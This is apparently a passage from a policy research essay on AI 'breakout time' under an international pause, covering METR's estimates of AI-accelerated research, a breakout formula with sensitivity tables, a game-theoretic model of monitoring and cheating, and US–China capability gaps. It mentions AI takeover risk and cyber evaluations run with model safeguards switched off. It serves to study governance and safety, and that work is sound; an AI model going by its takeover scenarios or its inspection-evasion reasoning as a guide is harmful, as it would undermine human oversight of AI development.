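The same history of progress supports an answer of about one year or of more than six, mainly because people disagree about how much of that progress came from compute. The lower rows count compute, which seems more realistic because AI companies spend heavily on experiments. They also set s to 1, which may be too pessimistic. Davidson thinks recent evidence has strengthened the first stage most, because a moderate rise in capability produced a big rise in research labour. Progress in the third row would speed up instead of slowing down if s were above about 1.8, and in the fourth row if s were above 2.5.

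### Whether scarce compute holds research back

Compute could be a bottleneck for automated research. A thousand automated researchers can propose a thousand changes to a training method overnight, but finding out which ones work takes chips, and the most important changes need large experiments. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were in use. The automated researchers also need chips to run. Udinmwen reports that researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. And if the advantages of the best methods appear only at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies, a program with fixed compute may never find them.

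The main evidence against a strict bottleneck comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

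METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, because progress still doubled when labour grew much faster but compute did not. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a constraint later.

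Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. For overall progress to double while compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally (a = 0.5), labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for discoveries becoming harder, Cotra suggests that the increase in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it is about twelvefold.

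This arithmetic makes the doubling look more impressive as evidence of what AI can do, but it also implies that ten times the labour produced only two or three times the algorithmic progress, which is already a considerable bottleneck. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, even if no faster than before. A program under a pause would have a fixed supply of compute, at least until it broke out and moved its chips back to research. With equal weights, tripling research compute at that point would multiply effort by about 1.7, in addition to whatever the automated researchers contributed.

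All of this assumes that AI caused the acceleration, which some commentators doubt. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speed-up, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, we can learn little from the finding about what happens when labour grows faster than compute.

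The data allow other readings too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. One model can change the trend considerably. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Anthropic's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index at 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it. The think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's own testing showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of reasoning models, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

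Some evidence comes from experiments rather than trend lines. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which models improved performance by 97% in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%. Each result concerns a single project with a measurable goal. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

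AI has very probably made research at the leading companies faster. A doubling of progress at Anthropic is a reasonable central estimate, but the share due to AI is much less certain than the doubling, because METR's reasons for the 80% figure are not public. The strict bottleneck view would be right only if nostalgebraist's explanation, or something like it, accounted for almost all of the speedup. Nothing measured so far shows whether the loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks either outcome is possible, and expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop doesn't keep accelerating.

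### A clock that changes speed

In the Iranian calculation, the enrichment rate changed only when somebody installed more or better centrifuges, which inspectors could see. An AI program can speed up during a breakout without installing anything. Suppose a program would need 12 months to reach the threshold at its initial pace. If its researchers train a better model after three months and the pace doubles, the remaining nine months of work take four and a half, and the whole breakout takes seven and a half. If the pace doubles again three months later, the total falls below seven months.

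The initial pace is also uncertain. For a program that would have needed 12 months at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace gives a breakout time of 4 to 11 months, before allowing for any further acceleration. Those estimates come from people with data that no rival government would have. The acceleration became visible with the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single step and the rate had otherwise not changed.

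Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it contained information that could help other developers move faster. A government would have the same reason to refuse a rival's inspectors, since the records that reveal its pace of research would also show the rival how to match it. Even full access may not settle the matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

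Published measurements can disagree about whether the pace of progress has changed. OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, while two indices of overall capability did not. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use a longer output, which pretraining loss doesn't capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI chose to publish its figures, but a state preparing to break out would have strong reasons to keep its best models and their scores secret.

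## A worked estimate and the size of its error

The parts of a breakout estimate fit into one formula. Suppose a program needs G times its current effective compute to reach the threshold. When it breaks out, it moves chips from customers to research, which multiplies its compute by S at once. Better algorithms have to supply the rest, a factor of G/S. At the historical pace they improve by a factor of a each year. If automated research makes that progress k times faster, they improve by a^(kT) in T years, and the program reaches the threshold when that equals G/S. Taking logarithms gives:

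T = ln(G/S) / (k ln a)

The letters a and k have different meanings here than in the growth model above. All the inputs are illustrative, and k stays constant during the breakout for simplicity. In Dean and Larsen's example, the limit cuts the research share of compute from 66% to 20%, so a company that lifted it would multiply its research compute by 3.3, which is the value of S. The value of a is 3, the usual rounded figure for algorithmic progress. If G is 30, G/S is 9.1, and its natural logarithm is 2.21. Dividing by ln 3, or 1.10, gives two years when automated research adds nothing (k = 1).

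| Gap G | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 year | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 30 | 2.0 years | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 300 | 4.1 years | 20 months | 9.9 months |

The 30-fold range for G, from 10 to 300, represents a fairly small disagreement about dates. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold, so effective compute at the frontier has grown about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a gap of 10 is ten months of progress and a gap of 300 is 25 months.

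The values of k are also within the range that researchers consider possible. METR, which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's estimate to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That figure covers all progress, so, as in Cotra's calculation, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more, about 2.7 times if compute kept growing fivefold a year. If AI caused the whole speed-up, the same arithmetic converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.7 to 5.9.

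### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the time needed to train the final model, so it would give a breakout time of zero if S were as large as G. Adding a 100-day training run would raise the shortest estimate in the table from 2.4 months to almost six, unless the program could do much of the training while its research continued.

Holding k constant makes the estimate too long if the program's AI improves during the breakout. In the table's middle case, the estimate would fall from 9.6 months to 7.2 if k doubled halfway through the work.

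A shortage of chips could have the opposite effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which is another reason to doubt that threefold yearly gains would continue with a fixed supply of chips. The formula also ignores that, in such a model, moving chips to research would help with experiments as well as training. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them well enough to know which is larger.

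### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case (G = 30, S = 3.3, a = 3, k = 2.5).

| Input | Range | Breakout time | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from automated research, k | 1 to 5 | 24 to 4.8 months | 5.0 |
| Gap, G | 10 to 300 | 4.8 to 20 months | 4.1 |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, a | 2 to 6 | 15 to 5.9 months | 2.6 |
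| Immediate increase in compute, S | 1 to 5 | 15 to 7.8 months | 1.9 |

The speed-up, k, matters most to the size of the error. Doubling k halves the breakout time, while doubling the gap, G, lengthens it by less than a third, because G is inside a logarithm. G would have to increase ninefold to cancel a doubling of k. G matters almost as much to the error only because its value is so uncertain.

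The estimate depends least on S, the input that inspectors could measure best. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could limit the error in a company's compute disclosures to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. An error of six percentage points in a research share of 20% would change the middle estimate by less than two months. Counting chips carefully is still worthwhile, but it cannot make up for not knowing G and k.

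The shortest and longest times in the first table differ by a factor of 20. For Iran under the 2015 limits, reasonable inputs gave eight to sixteen months, a factor of two. That range did not combine every extreme, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Using the highest figure for centrifuge output and the smallest bomb gives about five and a half months, which widens the Iranian range to a factor of three. The Iranian estimate also became less stable once it depended, as in Sharp's model, on how fast Iran could install new machines, and the AI estimate depends on that kind of speed from the start.

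Combining every extreme exaggerates the error for AI too, since the inputs are unlikely to be at their limits together. Treating the ranges for k, G and a as 90% intervals, and assuming their errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, gives a central estimate of about 11 months and a 90% range of about 3 to 35 months, which still spans a factor of ten.

Treating the gap and k as independent probably makes the range too narrow. A program close to automating research probably already has AI that greatly speeds up its research, so a small gap would tend to come with a large k. With a moderate correlation of −0.5 between the two, the range widens to between just under 3 months and about 43 months.

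### Whether anyone can measure the gap

To calculate G, an estimator must state the threshold in effective compute. The AI Futures Project has tried to do this for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It originally chose a time horizon such an AI would need and worked out the effective compute from that. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes large weaknesses in this method. It isn't clear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how quickly the horizon grows with effective compute, so their predictions can differ vastly. Lifland et al. now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

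In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At the four-month doubling time he then assumed, this change alone would bring the milestone about six months closer.

Estimates based on tests of current models can quickly become misleading, as two results from 2026 show. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). An estimator who used this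 test would have found a huge gap in March and none in November.

Part of that change came from the test setup, because the 100% score required one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. In July, OpenAI had tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026). The jump is therefore weaker evidence of sudden progress than it first appears, and stronger evidence of measurement error. A state breaking out would use the best setup it had, so a rival testing a similar model in a standard setup would overestimate the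 gap.

The second result came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and had no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer. A model first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

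The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right condition for judging a state that controls its own models. But nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real target could be harder to break into. Breaking into networks is also a different ability from automating research. The result is still relevant because a model that always fails a test might be one generation from passing it or five. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed that it had not reached that level of ability, but not how close the next models were to reaching it.

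A better test would have many steps of increasing difficulty, so that it showed a program's position before the program reached the top. Epoch AI's index works somewhat like this. An estimator would still have to decide which score corresponds to automated research, and no model has yet reached that point, so there is no data to calibrate the scale there.

### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasts offer another way to estimate the gap, since people who follow the field can weigh evidence that no single test captures. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports later dates from a survey in April and May. The median expert expected a version of AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster,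 someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

These forecasts have different endpoints. "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar. The survey's endpoint was a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming they did so before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A state breaking out would care little about commercial availability or cost, and might need only a system that can do research. The survey's dates are therefore too late for a breakout estimate, by an unknown amount.

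Much of the uncertainty remains even when forecasters use the same definition. The median expert gave the survey's milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which are 13 and 39 years away. The formula also cannot easily represent a forecast of 2050, because 24 years of 15-fold annual growth would imply a gap of about 10^28. Experts who give that date presumably expect growth to slow or obstacles that more effective compute would not remove.

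Forecasts can vary almost as much between methods as between forecasters. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone close to the automated research that would make a good breakout endpoint. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. These dates range from 3 to about 19 months after the forecasts were published in November 2026, even though they all come from one group working with much the same evidence. The forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows AI development, so they are not breakout times for a program under a pause.

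Nearly all forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared predictions with results. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

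Todd's comparison leans towards benchmarks and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario published in 2025. Still, other evidence supports the general finding that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. In its 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could do 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. An estimator with the same bias would overestimate breakout time, which is the more dangerous mistake for a rival relying on the estimate.

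### A range or a lower bound

An honest range would show how uncertain the estimate is, but it would do little to resolve disagreements between rivals. If the range were 3 to 35 months, a government could cite the upper end to justify waiting or the lower end to justify acting. A cautious rival would plan for the lower end in either case.

A lower bound is more useful here, since a rival mainly needs to know that it would have enough time. The target for Iran was a lower bound of one year, and *AI breakout time* recommends aiming for two to three years to secure the same bound for AI. If the errors are independent, as assumed earlier, 95% confidence of at least a year requires a central estimate of about 3.2 years, so the upper end of that range is nearly enough. Allowing for the correlation between G and k raises the required estimate to about four years.

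Negotiators could also turn the formula around and ask how large a gap an agreement must preserve:

G = S × a^(kT)

With S = 3.3 and a = 3, a breakout time of one year requires a gap of 10 if k is 1, 51 if k is 2.5 and about 800 if k is 5. A gap of about 800 represents two and a half years of frontier progress at the historical pace. If k were 5 and the true gap were 30, negotiators would have to cut the program's chips by about 96% to get one year, or somewhat less if fewer chips also slowed its research. Deleting the program's best models would take away their help with research for a while, but it would help less than the size of the setback suggests because the engineers would keep the chips and methods needed to train them again.

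Even this bound would depend on a guess about k. The bound for Iran rested on physics and a count of machines, but no known law limits how much automated research could speed up progress, and recent experience gives little reason to trust forecasters' worst cases. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's report implied a speedup of at least that size. One such surprise could be bad luck, but other forecasts also proved too slow, which suggests that a prudent bound should assume a larger k than most experts consider likely.

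The formula is more dependable for comparing two possible agreements, because dividing one breakout time by the other cancels k and a, as long as they are the same under both. An agreement that preserved a gap of 300 would give about twice the breakout time of one that preserved 30, whether that meant four years instead of two or ten months instead of five.

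## Why the time shrinks while a pause holds

A pause would stop companies from training stronger AI models, but they might still build data centres to serve their customers. A government that broke out later could use the added chips, so its breakout time would shrink even while everyone kept to the rules. The last section's middle case was a program 9.6 months from the threshold. If its compute quadrupled during a year of pause, the same formula would give 3.6 months by the end. The Iran deal was designed to keep breakout time from shrinking this way for its first ten years by capping both centrifuges and uranium.

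In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how growing compute would affect a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower. Gan calculates catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumed development while the leader stayed paused.

### Own research and diffusion

The follower makes progress by doing its own research, with its own chips and staff, and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Its engineers might read the leader's papers, steal its code or train a model on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). The follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

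Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, and g the gap at any later time. Let a be the progress that the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (The letters G and a meant something else in earlier formulas.) Once the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dg/dt = −(a + δg)

Starting from G, the gap after t months is:

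g(t) = (G + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when g reaches zero. Solving for that time gives:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the follower is six months behind and was keeping pace before the pause, with four fifths of its progress coming from diffusion. If one unit of capability is a month's progress at that pace, then G is 6, a is 0.2 and δG is 0.8, which makes δ about 0.133. The catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or 12 months. After six months the follower has closed about two thirds of the gap, but it has less left to copy and is moving at less than half its original speed, so the last third takes another six months.

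The figures of six and 12 months come from Lifland and colleagues, who put the US lead over China at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used these figures to infer the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured. If catching up takes 12 months, the implied share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

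### How growing compute erodes the time

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries, and that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The speed at which the follower could do its own research therefore doubles every year. Diffusion stays the same during the pause because the gap does. In the example, a rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after one year and 0.8 after two, and the formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.2 months. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up during the breakout as compute grows and the follower's AI improves, and the catch-up times are 8.6 and 5.7 months.

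Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see the same six-month gap throughout the pause, so the gap is a poor guide to how much time the leader has. As that time shrinks, an inspection system can become inadequate even if it works as well as before. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret program, they would find one that began at the start of the pause in time, but one that began a year later would overtake the leader before they found it.

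### When the agreement stops being worthwhile

Gan then asks how long two governments would keep choosing such a pause. At each review date, they decide whether to continue and how much monitoring to pay for. Each can then comply or secretly advance. Gan gives each outcome a value that is the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
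| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values combine the chance of survival, control over the future and the costs of development. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one wins. If both pause, Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, so the value is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A race has a 40% chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.8, so its value is 1.0.

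Cheating is tempting because it is worth 3.2 instead of 2.5. But if the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0. With these values, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%.

The monitoring needed to reach 32% depends on the time available. If inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m a month, their chance of finding a violation within w months is:

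1 − e^(−mw)

This equals 32% when mw is 0.383. With 12 months available, the rate m has to be 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With six months available, m has to double.

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, where m is the discovery rate, which limits m to 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate inspectors need 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to reach a 32% chance of discovery. Catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9, and from then on any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the pause.

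| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the pause is worth less than the race, which has a value of 1.0.

Deterrence in this sense would give a nervous rival only limited reassurance. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success. A government that wanted a 90% chance of discovering a breakout in time would need a discovery rate of 0.19 a month even at the start of the pause, about three and a half times what either country would pay for.

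### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months is sensitive to most of the inputs. The next table changes them one at a time, except in two rows, which make the countries equal in both compute and capability.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
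| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

With half-price monitoring, the agreement holds for as long as Gan's calculation applies. The example pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

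A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead, in months of full-speed progress, a cheater would need before its rival could no longer recover. The answer matters a lot for an agreement that lets trailing countries catch up.

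Unlike the other changes, matched safety research doesn't affect catch-up time. In Gan's simulations, having the follower do as much safety research as the leader cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. In the game, that cut raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country is willing to pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The leader's time to respond still shrinks, but both countries will tolerate this for longer.

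### How much weight the model can bear

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Small changes in such inputs affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

The assumed risks matter even more. In Lifland and colleagues' worked example, which supplied much of the calibration, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. When Gan uses that example's risks in the game, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race survivable, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed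 is 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the model, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the leader, but would then have nobody to copy, and its own research would run at 13% of the leader's pace. The leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it waited the full three years to restart. The 18.9 months therefore apply to governments that fear a rival's temporary lead, perhaps because the rival could use it for an attack, and not to governments that care only about who finishes first.

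The date should therefore not guide how long a pause lasts. The claim that breakout time shrinks during a pause is much better supported, since it requires only that compute keeps growing and that more compute speeds up research. It also holds if breakout time means the time to reach a fixed threshold, regardless of who is ahead. Gan may even understate the shrinkage by assuming that the pause stops all capability research, which leaves out any backlog of unused methods.

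### The gap between US and Chinese models

A six-month lag is close to most recent measurements. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI has found a smaller gap between the best open-weight and closed models, four months since January 2026. That is a rough guide to the national gap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

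The measured gap depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide. Some measures can't be converted into months. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

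The gap also varies between fields. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap in general ability. But the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

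If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress whatever the lag, catch-up time is about twice the lag. A four-month lag would then give the leader eight months instead of 12, and by the simple formula that time would reach Gan's critical window after about five months of pause. With an eight-month lag, catch-up would take 16 months.

A pause would probably change the lag, so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese progress into homegrown capabilities and those obtained from the United States through means such as distillation and espionage. This is close to Gan's division, but they also count smuggled chips as American help. Smuggled chips would keep working after American progress stopped, so in Gan's terms they belong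 with the follower's own research. A large American contribution to Chinese AI therefore doesn't guarantee that China would catch up slowly.

Reducing diffusion would lengthen the breakout time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the initial 12, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. Governments and companies are already trying both. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. An agreement might reduce this advantage, since inspectors would see more of each country's work and China might demand access to chips in return for joining.

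### Capping the growth of chips

The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips. The follower's own research would then have no more compute in the second year of a pause than in the first, and catch-up time would stay close to its initial level. A partial limit would also help, because in the simple formula, catch-up time takes twice as long to fall to any given level when compute grows half as fast. MIRI's draft treaty would allow limits on chip production partly for this reason.

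Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* leans towards a cap, with slow and controlled improvements in software instead. Its main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that start with a cap can still build more chips if they later need them, but if they build first and then find that they can't control the chips, they have to destroy hardware that has become very valuable.

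*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues the opposite. It favors letting AI improve somewhat during a slowdown so that it can help with safety research, preferably through more chips rather than better algorithms. Inspectors can watch and guard chips, but algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more compute, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in internal signals that people can't follow. Forethought accepts that improving AI through compute is probably safer in this respect.

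Better algorithms could also make a cap ineffective. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that heavy limits on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Another warned that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A third thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

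A cap seems the best available way to keep breakout time long, because it removes the cause of the erosion and doesn't require anyone to react quickly. The argument that extra chips make progress safer is also weaker during a complete pause, when nobody is supposed to be making AI more capable. But a cap would leave customers with less computing than they want, and it would have to come with limits on research.

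### Tightening the standard at each review

Governments could instead let compute grow and require faster detection over time, as Gan suggests. In the main example, discovering a secret program and restarting in response would have to take less than 12 months at the start, less than 8.6 months after one year, and less than 5.7 months after two.

This would keep the inspections adequate, but catch-up time would continue to fall. The monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles over the first two years, and in Gan's example the governments refuse to pay for it before those two years are up. Better technology could reduce the cost, but both countries would still have to accept more intrusive inspections at every review, and a country that benefited from the erosion could refuse. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking decision procedures, although the plan details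 how to make compute visible and how to destroy it. A tightening standard would need such a procedure, including a rule for what happens when the countries can't agree.

One possible rule is that the pause ends unless both countries accept the new standard. Gan also suggests scheduling an earlier restart, because cheating can't succeed if the leader resumes before the follower catches up. But a short pause leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month joint pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 36-month pause reduces it to 2.3%. Those figures assume that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

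### Destroying compute built since the deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes a third approach in a detailed scenario for a policy it calls Plan A. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040. Companies keep building data centres throughout, but if the deal collapses, both countries lose the compute they have added since the deal began. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

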